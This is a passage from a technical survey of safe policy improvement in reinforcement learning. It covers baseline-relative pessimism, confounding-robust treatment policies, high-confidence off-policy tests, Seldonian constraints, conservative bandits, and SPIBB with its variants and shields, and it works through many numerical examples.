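| Walker, medium data | 62.0 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| Pen, human demonstrations | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 |
| Relocating a ball, human demonstrations | 86.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the first two rows, absolute pessimism scores below the policy that produced the data, and relative pessimism scores well above it. Both methods do poorly in the last two rows. Plain imitation scored only 34.4 on the pen task and 0 on the ball task, so these learners most likely couldn't reproduce what the human demonstrators did, and a guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline is little help to a learner that can't copy it.

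Cheng and colleagues note that the critic can also be built from a learned model of the environment, which makes the method similar to the one Petrik and colleagues started with.

### When the records leave something out

More data reduce the uncertainty in all of these cases, but in medical records some of it never goes away. Doctors choose treatments partly for reasons they don't write down, and the same reasons often affect how patients fare. Statisticians call this hidden confounding. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, give the example of hormone replacement therapy, which an observational study suggested reduced coronary heart disease by 40 to 50 percent. In the parallel clinical trial, researchers had to stop the treatment early because heart disease had risen dangerously.

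Kallus and Zhou limit the hidden influence by assuming that the true odds of a patient receiving a treatment differ from the odds estimated from the records by at most a factor of Γ (gamma). If the estimated chance is 50 percent and Γ is 2, the true chance is between one third and two thirds. At Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding. Nobody can estimate Γ from the data, so someone has to choose it by judgment, for instance by asking whether a missing variable could matter as much as age does.

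The method then selects the policy with the smallest worst-case regret against a baseline, usually the current standard of care. If Γ is large enough to cover the true confounding, the new policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from a statistical error that shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. A clearly negative worst-case regret guarantees an improvement, which the hospital can check for before it changes anything. In a case study based on the hormone data, the method improved on the baseline in settings where policies that ignored the confounding did harm.

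With hidden confounding, the treatment that relative caution chooses can depend on the baseline. Suppose the records show only that patients spend between 4 and 6 days in hospital without a drug and between 3 and 5.5 with it, and that either figure could be anywhere in its range. Absolute caution chooses the drug, because its worst case is 5.5 days rather than 6. Relative caution keeps the drug if that is the baseline, but if the baseline is no drug, it rejects the drug because it could add 1.5 days. Keeping the baseline in both cases is an example of Bewley's inertia. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that the absolute and relative rules coincide when there is no hidden confounding.

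*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) claims that the two are equivalent even with confounding, but the drug example is a counterexample. The claim does hold for the regret bound used in the paper, which subtracts the baseline's best value from the new policy's worst. The baseline's part of that bound is a constant, so it can't affect which policy ranks highest. But this is the standard robust test again, with the same weakness. Suppose a new protocol gives the drug only to a tenth of patients, for whom it saves at least one day, and leaves the rest without it, with stays of 4 to 6 days. In a same-model comparison, the untouched patients cancel out, and the protocol saves at least 0.1 days per patient. The separate bound adds 1.8 days of uncertainty about patients whose treatment hasn't changed, so it can't certify the improvement.

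Experiments by Hess and colleagues nevertheless show that the relative method returns to its baseline as Γ grows, giving up real improvements. They simulated increasing amounts of confounding and measured each method's regret against assigning treatments at random, so lower scores are better. At Γ = 2, the relative method of Kallus and Zhou scored −1.21 and the new absolute method −1.12. At Γ = 6 the scores were −0.40 and −0.89, and at Γ = 16 they were −0.08 and −0.30.

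That is partly intended, since a larger Γ means weaker evidence for any change. But on data adapted from a trial of home visits to infants, the relative method scored −0.02 even with Γ set to 1, while the absolute method scored −2.42. At Γ = 1 the set contains a single possibility, so there is no worst case to guard against and the problem must lie in the estimates. Hess and colleagues attribute it to dividing by estimated treatment probabilities, which makes the results unstable. A better estimator for the relative rule might close much of this gap. The rest of the loss depends on the baseline, because going back to a well-tested standard of care gives up far less than going back to treatment at random.

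## Deploying a new policy only after a statistical test

Kallus and Zhou's relative method was unstable because it divided by estimated treatment probabilities. That division is part of importance weighting, a technique that estimates how well a policy would do without running it. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses it to put a lower limit on a new policy's return. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by the same researchers, turns that limit into a deployment rule that keeps the baseline until held-out data show, with a chosen confidence, that a candidate is better. The rule needs no model of the environment, only records of the baseline in use, including the probability with which it chose each action.

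### Estimating a policy that nobody has run

Suppose a shop's baseline policy emails a discount to a random 20 percent of customers, and a candidate policy would email it to 80 percent. Of 100 customers on record, 20 got the discount and 10 of them bought something. The other 80 got no discount and 16 of them did. The candidate would send the discount four times as often as the baseline, so each customer who got it counts as four. It would withhold the discount a quarter as often, so each customer who didn't get it counts as a quarter of a customer. The estimated share of buyers under the candidate is (10 × 4 + 16 × 0.25) / 100 = 44 percent, compared with the 26 percent who bought under the baseline.

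The multipliers 4 and 0.25 are likelihood ratios, the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the baseline. When a policy makes a series of decisions, each record is a trajectory, which lists the states, actions and rewards from start to finish. Its likelihood ratio is the product of the ratios at every step:

w = π(a₁ | s₁) / π_B(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_T | s_T) / π_B(a_T | s_T)

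Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply each one by its w. The average of these weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's return if the baseline sometimes takes every action that the candidate might take. Otherwise the estimate tends to be too low, because actions the baseline never takes add nothing to it. Underestimating is the safer error, but if the baseline always takes the same action in a given state, no w can exceed 1, so no candidate can look better than the baseline.

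An estimate alone doesn't justify deployment, so the method computes a lower confidence bound, a number that the true return exceeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The textbook way is Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts a margin from the average of *n* values:

margin = b × √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here *b* is the largest possible value. For the baseline's own returns, *b* is 1, and 150 trajectories give a margin of 0.1 at 95 percent confidence.

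### Why long horizons hurt

For a candidate, *b* is the largest possible likelihood ratio, which grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the ratio can reach 1.2 at each of 50 steps, the product can reach about 9,100. The data needed grow with the square of *b*, so the same margin of 0.1 now takes about 12 billion trajectories.

That figure is so large because Hoeffding's inequality allows for values that almost never occur. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They recorded 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest they observed was about 316 and the average was 0.191.

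They therefore cap every weighted return at some value *c*. Weighted returns are never negative, so capping can only lower their true average, and a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the candidate's return. They then apply an inequality that uses the observed variance and divides *c* by *n* instead of √n. A low cap discards real returns, but a high one widens the margin. They choose *c* on a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest, because the inequality holds only if the cap is chosen without looking at the data used to compute the bound.

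| Method, on the same 100,000 trajectories | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |
| Observed variance, no cap | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality, which uses the largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Observed variance with a cap | 0.154 |

Since no return can be below 0, the first two bounds are worthless.

In the 50-step example, suppose the baseline picks each of two actions with probability 0.5 and the candidate picks the first with probability 0.6, so the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8. The average squared ratio is 1.04 per step and about 7 over all 50 steps, so the weighted returns vary much less than you would expect from a maximum of 9,100. The capped bound then also needs far fewer trajectories, roughly 15,000 instead of 12 billion.

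But the average squared ratio also grows exponentially with the number of steps, reaching about 330 million over 500 steps. It's just as sensitive to how far the candidate departs from the baseline. If the candidate picks the first action with probability 0.9, the average reaches about 55 billion in 50 steps. So the method suits short problems and candidates close to the baseline. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues that the method needs too much data to be used where data are scarce, as in robotics. Some later methods cap the ratios at a level calibrated to the risk the user accepts.

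### Search, test once, and deploy or give up

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the user sets a minimum return, normally the baseline's estimated return, and an error probability δ. The algorithm puts a fifth of the trajectories into a training set and the rest into a test set. It uses the training set to choose a single candidate, the policy with the best predicted return among those it predicts will pass the test. If it predicts that none will pass, it chooses the one with the highest predicted lower bound. It then uses the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the baseline stays in use.

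Splitting the data matters because a search that tries many policies will find some that look good by luck. If the algorithm tested two policies on the same data, each with a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing, the chance of at least one mistake could be as high as 10 percent. A real search covers far more than two policies. Testing a single candidate on fresh data keeps the chance at 5 percent.

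With few trajectories, the search often picks a candidate that performs very well on the training set and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues make this less likely by searching only mixtures of the baseline and a new policy. If the baseline takes an action 40 percent of the time, an equal mixture must take it between 20 and 70 percent of the time. The algorithm chooses the proportions by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on part of the training set and checking on the rest. On the mountain car, this cut the data needed for a safe improvement from 900 trajectories to 400.

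They also offer two looser ways to compute the bound. Student's t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns follows a normal distribution, while the bootstrap estimates that distribution by resampling the data 2,000 times. Neither the assumption nor the estimate is exact, so they call these methods "semi-safe". In 100,000 simulated trials with skewed data, the capped bound was never wrong, which shows how conservative it is. The bootstrap's error rate was close to the permitted 5 percent, and the t-test's was lower until the samples were large.

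### How much data the experiments took

The digital-marketing test in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* used a simulator that Adobe had trained on records from a large company's website. The policy chooses between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor and receives a reward of 1 for each click. Visitors click on about 0.38 percent of the advertisements shown, so most trajectories contain no reward. The baseline policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per visitor, and the candidate about 0.086.

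With 2 million trajectories, the 95 percent lower bound was 0.077, just above the baseline. Thomas and colleagues note that such a small guaranteed gain might not cover the cost of switching, so they collected 3 million more trajectories under the baseline, which raised the bound to 0.0803. A site with several hundred thousand visitors a day can gather that much data in a few weeks. But deploying the candidate without waiting would have earned roughly 28,500 more clicks from those 3 million visitors.

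*High Confidence Policy Improvement* reports much smaller numbers of trajectories. Its tests used a four-by-four grid, the mountain car, and a marketing problem built from another company's data, all at δ = 0.05. The bootstrap version could certify improvements with as few as 50 trajectories. On the mountain car, the capped version never changed the policy with 50 trajectories, improved it with 900, and found an optimal policy with 5,000.

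The algorithm wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6 percent of mountain-car runs, and never on the grid or in the marketing problem. The marketing result is weak evidence because each version ran only ten times, and ten runs without a mistake are compatible with a true error rate as high as 26 percent.

Most of these runs repeated the procedure, deploying each approved policy and using it to collect more data. This speeds up learning, but each round adds another chance of approving a bad policy. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's claim about this risk. The chance of at least one bad approval in *k* rounds is at most *k*δ, so at δ = 0.05 the bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. The version in the experiments also reused old test data that had already influenced the choice of later candidates,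 so its guarantee is only approximate after the first change of policy.

*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same rule to a self-driving car's planner. The planner adopts a new policy only if a bootstrap lower bound on its return exceeds the current policy's estimated return, and it switches to a rule-based policy whenever that policy appears better. The paper reports returns 44.7 percent higher than those of a standard reinforcement-learning planner when another car suddenly cuts in. It describes the improvement as monotonic, but a series of statistical tests cannot guarantee that.

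All these guarantees also assume that the environment stays the same. Thomas and colleagues note that advertisers often retrain their policies every day because the environment changes.

### Constraints that the user chooses

The 2015 test looks only at the return. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extend the method to other quantities. The user supplies a measure *g* of undesirable behaviour, with values above 0 counting as unacceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

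P( g(solution) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user can set several constraints at once, each with its own δ. The 2015 method is the special case in which the only undesirable behaviour is a fall in return.

The main example is a calculator that tells a person with type 1 diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal. The constraint is that a new policy mustn't increase low blood sugar, which can cause confusion, coma or death. In a detailed simulation of human metabolism, an ordinary learning algorithm often proposed policies that increased it, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. A penalty only lowers the reward, and an algorithm with little data can misjudge the total reward a policy will earn. The Seldonian algorithm found safe improvements with between one and five months of data, and it never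 increased low blood sugar in 200 trials.

The framework also covers ordinary prediction. With data on 43,303 Brazilian students, standard methods on average predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 of each other, with about 95 percent probability.

Thomas and colleagues say that their framework doesn't prevent harm that the user never considered. In the traffic simulator, an engineer could have set a limit on the queues at the ramps, but only by anticipating them.

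### A running budget for experiments

A test on old records can't credit an action that the baseline never takes, so at some point somebody has to try it. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, ask how a company can do this while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. A bandit problem is one in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. In the usual form of the constraint, which *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) also uses, the total reward must never fall below a set fraction of what the default option would have earned:

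total reward after t rounds ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀, for every t

Here μ₀ is the default's average reward and α is the share of it that the company is willing to risk.

Suppose a café's usual lunch menu earns $100 a day and the owner sets α at 0.1. A new menu might earn nothing. After nine days of the usual menu she has $900, which is exactly what the rule requires by day ten, so she can afford one trial. If the new menu earns $120, she has enough to try it again the next day. If it earns nothing, she has to serve the usual menu for another nine days before the next trial.

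Wu and colleagues prove that, when rewards have stable averages, no algorithm that satisfies the constraint can learn with much less loss than theirs. The constraint seems to add more loss when an adversary sets the rewards.

The budget limits only the total loss, so it permits some losses that a test beforehand is meant to prevent. The total is probably the right quantity to limit for a café, but in a hospital, nine days of good results for other people are no help to the patient who receives a bad treatment on day ten.

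### Doing without held-out data

Reserving four fifths of the records for one test leaves little data for the search. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, avoid the split for problems in which each decision is independent of the others, such as recommending a film. Each record in these problems contains one decision, so it also needs only one likelihood ratio instead of a long product of them.

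The learner uses an upper bound on policy cost that holds simultaneously for every policy in a class, so it can search the whole class using all the data. It picks the policy with the lowest bound and deploys it if that bound is below the baseline's cost. Otherwise, it keeps the baseline and collects more data.

The wider search requires a penalty for distance from the baseline. The bound treats each policy as a random mixture of fixed decision rules, and the penalty grows with the KL divergence between the new mixture and the baseline's, which is the average logarithm of their likelihood ratio. For example, suppose an older bound of this kind is applied to a million records, with losses on a scale of length 1 and baseline probabilities below 10 percent counted as 10 percent. If the estimated loss is in the middle of the scale, a KL divergence of 10 adds about 0.06 to it, and a divergence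 of 100 adds about 0.15. Sakhi and colleagues derive tighter bounds than this one and report that they can guarantee improvements in practical settings. They also point out that many earlier methods replaced the penalty's exact size with a tuning parameter, which forfeits the guarantee, and that some of the resulting policies did no better than the baseline.

### What an all-or-nothing test loses

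A policy passes or fails the test as a whole, so one poorly understood change can cause several good ones to be rejected. Suppose a clinic's new protocol changes the treatment of a common condition and of a rare one. The change for the common condition adds an estimated 0.05 to the clinic's average result, with a standard error of 0.01. The change for the rare condition has an estimated effect of 0, with a standard error of 0.06, because doctors have seldom tried the new treatment. The 95 percent lower bound on the combined effect is about −0.05, so the protocol fails. The change for the common condition would have passed alone, with a lower bound of about 0.03.

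The search in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* reduces this problem by favouring candidates that are likely to pass the test, but it uses only a fifth of the data to predict which ones will. The test also approves changes together, so if the rare change did some harm, both could still pass if the gain from the common one was large enough.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner remove the doubtful parts of a new policy before the test. The method handles choices between two treatments. It uses half of its training data to find the policy that looks best and all the policies that look nearly as good. For each of these near-best policies, it considers a version of the best policy that abstains wherever the two disagree. It uses the other half of the training data to choose among these versions, with a small bonus for abstaining. The baseline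 policy applies wherever the chosen version abstains.

The method tests each new policy on separate data by directly estimating the difference between it and the baseline. Patients whom both policies treat alike cancel out, as they do in a same-model comparison. The method tries up to five bonuses, from 0 to 0.2, and returns the first policy that passes. It divides the permitted 5 percent error among the tests to allow for repeated testing.

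In simulations with synthetic data, the method wrongly approved a policy at most 5 percent of the time, over more than 2,000 repetitions. With 1,000 or more records, it also improved on the baseline more often, and by more, than two versions of the 2015 algorithm. With 500 or fewer records, simply testing the policy that looked best worked better. The test relies on a normal approximation, so the method is semi-safe in the 2015 sense. It also assumes no hidden confounding.

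If all five tests fail, the baseline stays in place in every state, even those where the evidence for a change was good. Laroche and colleagues avoid this by deciding state by state whether to fall back on the baseline.

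## Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues call their algorithm safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB. The user chooses a threshold, N. If the records contain fewer than N examples of an action in some state, the new policy takes that action exactly as often as the baseline does, and the algorithm optimizes only the remaining probability. ("Bootstrapping" here means leaning on the baseline and has nothing to do with resampling data.)

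### One junction, three roads

Suppose a commuter's records contain 100 arrivals at a junction with three roads, and N is 10.

| Road | Baseline probability | Times taken | Estimated value | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.60 | 60 | 4 | 0 |
| Ring road | 0.35 | 35 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Back lane | 0.05 | 5 | 9 | 0.05 |

The algorithm takes five steps:

1. Count how often each action occurs in each state, and mark every pair with a count below N. At this junction, that is only the back lane.
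2. Estimate each pair's average reward and the chances of each next state from the records.
3. Starting with the baseline as the current policy, calculate each action's value in this estimated model, assuming that the current policy makes all later decisions.
4. In every state, give the marked actions their baseline probabilities and give everything else to the unmarked action with the highest value. The ring road therefore gets 0.60 + 0.35.
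5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

An ordinary learning method would send the commuter down the back lane every day based on only five trips. With SPIBB, she keeps taking it one time in twenty. As her records grow, fewer pairs fall below N and the constraint gradually disappears.

A variant of the algorithm lets marked actions lose probability but not gain it. If the back lane's estimated value from the five trips had been 2, the variant would stop choosing it, while the original would still choose it 5 percent of the time. Laroche and colleagues prove a guarantee only for the original.

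### What the theorem promises

The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = 4V_max / (1 − γ) × √( (2/N) × ln( 2|S||A| × 2^|S| / δ ) ) − estimated gain

V_max is the largest magnitude a return can have. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which errors can build up, which is 20 when γ is 0.95. The square root bounds the model's error for a pair that occurs N times in the records. It includes the numbers of states and actions, |S| and |A|, because the bound must hold for every pair at once, and 2^|S| because it must hold for every possible grouping of the next states. The estimated gain is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the estimated model. It can't be negative, because the algorithm can copy the baseline everywhere.

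Rare pairs don't appear in the formula because the proof treats them as part of the environment. The new policy handles them exactly as the baseline does, so "take the ring road, then do whatever the baseline does with any rare actions that come up" can count as a single move. If the baseline produced the records, they show how such moves turn out.

With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, N = 10 and δ = 0.05, the factor in front of the square root is 80 V_max, the logarithm is about 25.6 and the square root is about 2.26. That makes ζ about 181 V_max before subtracting the estimated gain. No policy can lose more than 2 V_max, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at N = 10, and any case for using the algorithm there has to come from experiments. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the baseline earns 0.4, as in the grid that Laroche and colleagues use, N has to be about 2 million just to bring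 the first term of ζ down to 0.4, the baseline's entire return.

### Testing small thresholds

An agent has to cross a five-by-five grid from one corner to the other. Each move goes in the intended direction 75 percent of the time and in some other direction otherwise. The best policy earns 0.6. For each dataset size, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets, trained a policy on each with every method, and calculated the average result over all runs and over the worst 1 percent.

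Plain learning, which trusts the estimated model, improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced terrible policies, sometimes even with large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that a large dataset may contain only one or two examples of them, and one lucky example can make a bad action look excellent. SPIBB did at least as well as the baseline even in the worst 1 percent of runs, except that the original version fell slightly short with a low N and only 10 trajectories. The variant did better than the original both on average and in the worst 1 percent of runs, although it has no guarantee.

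Maximin did worse than plain learning. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data were most plentiful, and did not head for the goal. (With its usual safety test, maximin returned the baseline.) Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty worked very well on average when the penalty's scale was 0.003, though some runs with small datasets were disastrous. At 0.004 the method was too cautious to approach the goal, and at 0.002 it behaved like plain learning. The theory behind the penalty requires a scale of about 100.

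Laroche and colleagues also ran a deployment test of the kind Thomas and colleagues proposed, using Student's t-test. They tried a range of confidence levels and chose 10 percent as the best compromise between average results and safety, so the lower bound may be wrong up to nine times in ten. At that level the test was nearly safe, but its results remained well short of the best policy's. Their version also computes lower bounds for eleven mixtures of the baseline and a new policy on the same test data and keeps the highest, whereas the 2015 algorithm runs a single test.

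Neither method has a meaningful guarantee at these settings, so this comparison is between two rules of thumb. The theory still favours SPIBB for long tasks, where importance weighting works poorly, because the slack in SPIBB's guarantee grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) for a given V_max.

How much SPIBB helps depends on the quality of the baseline. Laroche and colleagues tested this in randomly generated environments with 50 states. When the baseline was only a tenth of the way from random behaviour to the best policy, plain learning was safer and better on average, and SPIBB was too conservative with small datasets. When the baseline was nine tenths of the way, only SPIBB counted as safe in the worst 1 percent of runs. Laroche and colleagues still count a policy as good if it falls below the baseline by half the baseline's remaining distance to the best policy, which for the stronger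 baseline is 5 percent of the distance from random to best.

Another experiment used a simulated helicopter, whose exact states almost never recur because its position and speed vary continuously. Instead of counting how often an action was taken in a state, the algorithm adds up how similar that state is to each recorded state where the action was taken. An ordinary deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst tenth of runs got the lowest possible score. With SPIBB, the network beat the baseline on average for every N from 1 up, and in the worst tenth of runs for every N from 8 up. No theorem covers these approximate counts. They also depend on a good measure of similarity, which is easy to find for two positions and two speeds but harder for data such as medical histories.

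### A budget for departing from the baseline

A threshold treats 9 observations and 10 completely differently. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget, ε, for departures from the baseline in each state *s*:

Σ e(s, a) × |π(a | s) − π_B(a | s)| ≤ ε

The sum runs over the actions, and e(s, a) measures the uncertainty about each one, which is inversely proportional to the square root of its count. Suppose that at the commuter's junction e is 1 divided by the square root of the count and ε is 0.1. She can then move about 34 percentage points of probability from the motorway to the ring road, or about 17 to the back lane. SPIBB would let her move all 60 points to the ring road and none to the back lane.

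Nadjahi and colleagues prove that the method is safe if the average uncertainty about the next state and action is less than 1/γ times the uncertainty about the present ones. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, show that this assumption can fail when an action leads to two different states. If the action occurs 100 times and leads to each state equally often, the records contain about 50 visits to each, so the uncertainty there is √2 (about 1.41) times as large. With γ = 0.95, the assumption's limit is about 1.05. In tests on random environments, they found no baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption at any γ above 0.6.

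This invalidates the proof but doesn't show that the method is dangerous, and the method performed well in Scholl and colleagues' experiments. They repair the guarantee by requiring that, in every state, the new policy's actions be at least as good on average as the baseline's, judged by the returns that followed each action in the records. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the loss is then at most ε × G_max / (1 − γ), where G_max is the largest absolute return possible in a single run.

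Nadjahi and colleagues had a similar theorem that used values calculated from the estimated model. Scholl and colleagues don't see how the inequality used in its proof could apply to these values, because it concerns averages of independent observations. Their own proof needs the recorded returns to be independent. This is also a strong requirement, because returns measured from different points in one long recording share many of the same rewards.

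### What a useful guarantee costs

Scholl and colleagues then asked how much data the guarantees require to be informative. Their test problem, Wet Chicken, has 25 states and 5 actions. A boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall, but goes back to the start if it falls over the edge. The baseline earns 29.5, the best policy 43.1 and random paddling 20.7. They set ζ to 8, which guarantees a return of at least 21.5, barely better than random paddling.

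Even for this weak guarantee, SPIBB needs roughly 2 million observations of a pair before it can change anything, so Scholl and colleagues did not test it. They tested two forms of the repaired budget method, one of which uses the observed variance to measure uncertainty more tightly. They also tested a method that lowers each action's value according to its estimated variance. The table gives average returns over the worst 1 percent of 10,000 runs.

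| Recorded steps | Repaired budget | Repaired budget, observed variance | Variance penalty | Minimum promised by variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The variance penalty looks best with a million steps, and its guaranteed minimum is close to its actual performance. But the guarantee is only approximate, because it assumes normally distributed values and ignores correlations between errors. All the bounds held in every run, which suggests that they are looser than necessary.

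When Scholl and colleagues tuned the methods for performance instead, they set N to 7 or 10 for SPIBB and δ to 1 for the budget methods, which means requiring no confidence at all. The best method that restricts the policy was a version of the budget method that counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget, and it has no proof of safety. Methods that penalize uncertain actions generally did better on average, while those that restrict the policy did better in the worst 1 percent of runs.

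### Getting more from the same records

The data that SPIBB needs grow in proportion to the number of states because of the term 2^|S|. In 2023, Wienhöft and colleagues reduced this requirement by breaking each transition with many possible outcomes into a series of two-way splits. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) gives the resulting formulas, in which the data needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of states. For the 25-state grid, the requirement falls from about 2 million observations per pair to about 1.1 million. With 1,000 states, it would fall by a factor of about 30. At N = 10, the slack on the grid drops from 181 V_max to about 73 V_max, still far more than any policy could lose.

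Engelen and colleagues further reduce the data needed by using knowledge about the environment. If a robot's wheels slip with the same unknown probability on every tile, 8 observations on each of 25 tiles can count as 200 observations for estimating that probability. Their version of SPIBB pools counts this way whenever the user knows that two pairs share probabilities. On a grid and in rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, it needed less than a hundredth of the data that ordinary SPIBB did.

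They also remove any action whose best possible outcome is worse than what the agent could guarantee by acting differently, since no optimal policy uses such an action. Finding these actions requires knowing the rewards and which transitions are possible, but no records. In a taxi simulator and a version of Pac-Man, removing them also reduced the data needed by up to two orders of magnitude. A more exact method was impractical because one program took six hours to establish that a single action couldn't be removed.

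Pooling also lets one wrong estimate affect many states at once. In three of the five environments, some runs ended below the baseline, and the losses were more severe with pooling than without it. Raising N from 200 to 1,000 reduced these losses in rock-paper-scissors. Engelen and colleagues point out that every loss was within the permitted ζ, but this isn't very reassuring when ζ is so large. For the 25-state grid, even N = 200 gives a ζ of about 25 V_max under the newer formula.

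### When the baseline is itself unsafe

SPIBB copies the baseline's rare actions even if they are dangerous. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield, a rule that forbids actions that are too risky. The user specifies which states are unsafe, which ones the agent should reach, and which transitions are possible. The method uses the records to put an interval around each transition probability. For each action, it then calculates the worst-case chance that the agent enters an unsafe state before reaching a target or never reaches one, assuming the safest possible choices afterwards. If this chance exceeds a limit, such as 20 percent, the shield forbids the action and divides the baseline's probability for it equally among the permitted actions. SPIBB then starts from this shielded baseline.

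With a chosen confidence, 90 percent in the experiments, every action the shield permits is within the risk limit in the real environment. The policy's total risk can still exceed that limit. Suppose a path carries a 15 percent chance of falling into a hole and otherwise leads back to the start, where a perfectly safe route is also available. The shield permits the path because the agent could take the safe route next time. But a policy that takes the path five times has a 56 percent chance of falling. Galesloot and colleagues say they ignore past risk to keep the calculation manageable. The guarantee of improvement is also now relative to the shielded baseline, which may earn less reward than the original.

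In four test problems, with 1,000 runs each, shielding generally improved average and worst-case results, most clearly with small datasets. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1 percent of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. Part of this advantage presumably comes from giving the shielded methods information about which states are unsafe.

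The shield's guarantee is also weakest where the gains are largest, because it assumes that every state has at least one action within the limit. On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, the interval around each estimated probability still extends roughly 0.7 on either side after ten observations of an action, so a state may have no action within the limit. The method then permits the least risky action and any others with similar risk, without a guarantee. With few records, its policies on Frozen Lake avoided the holes but never reached the goal, like the maximin policies that stayed in the middle of the grid.

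## Improving the policy in small, bounded steps

SPIBB works from a fixed set of records. A learner that can keep collecting data can instead change its policy slightly, run the new policy, and repeat, using the current policy as the baseline for each update. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains why the changes should be small. Values learned under one policy predict another policy's performance well when the two reach similar states, as similar policies do. This gives a theoretical limit on how far each update can safely go.

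### The performance difference lemma

An action's advantage is the amount by which it beats the current policy's usual behaviour in the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the expected return from state *s* under the current policy π, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action *a* there and following π afterwards. The advantage of the action is the difference, Q(s, a) − V(s). If a commuter at some junction usually takes 30 minutes to get home, but 28 if she takes the ring road and then drives as usual, the ring road has an advantage of 2 minutes. The current policy's actions have an average advantage of zero in every state.

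Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove that these advantages give the exact difference in return between the current policy and any other policy π′:

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × average of A(s, a) over the states and actions of π′

(J is the plain discounted sum here, and the average weights each state by the discounted share of time that π′ spends in it.)

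To see why, we can follow the new policy and compute r + γV(next state) − V(present state) at each step, where r is the reward. On average, this equals the advantage of the action taken. If we multiply the result for step *t* by γᵗ and add up all the steps, every V except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. This leaves the new policy's return minus the old policy's expected return from the starting state.

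The average is hard to estimate because it is taken over the states the new policy visits, while the learner's data come from the states the old policy visited. Suppose a new policy has a commuter turn off the main road whenever she can. Each decision to turn off saves her 1 minute if she then drives through the back streets as she always has. But the new policy also changes her decisions in the back streets, where she has little data, and each of those loses her 10 minutes. Under the old policy, she makes only 1 percent of her decisions in the back streets, so the new policy's average advantage over the old policy's states is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89 minutes. If she makes half her decisions there under the new policy, the average over its own states is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5 minutes. With γ = 0.9, she expects to gain 8.9 minutes but loses 45.

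With exact advantages, she could avoid this problem by taking the best action in every state. No advantage would then be negative, so the average over the states the new policy visits couldn't be negative either. This is the classical method of policy iteration. With estimated values, the new policy can be worse than the old one. Kakade and Langford cite a bound that allows the return to fall by up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest error, which is 198 times the error at γ = 0.99.

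### Mixing in a little of the new policy

Kakade and Langford's remedy, conservative policy iteration, follows the new policy with a small probability α at each decision and the old one otherwise:

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′

In a slightly simplified form, their bound is

J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ αĀ / (1 − γ) − 2γεα² / (1 − γ)²

Ā is the average advantage of the actions π′ would choose in the states the old policy visits, and the learner can estimate it. ε is the largest absolute value this average takes in any single state.

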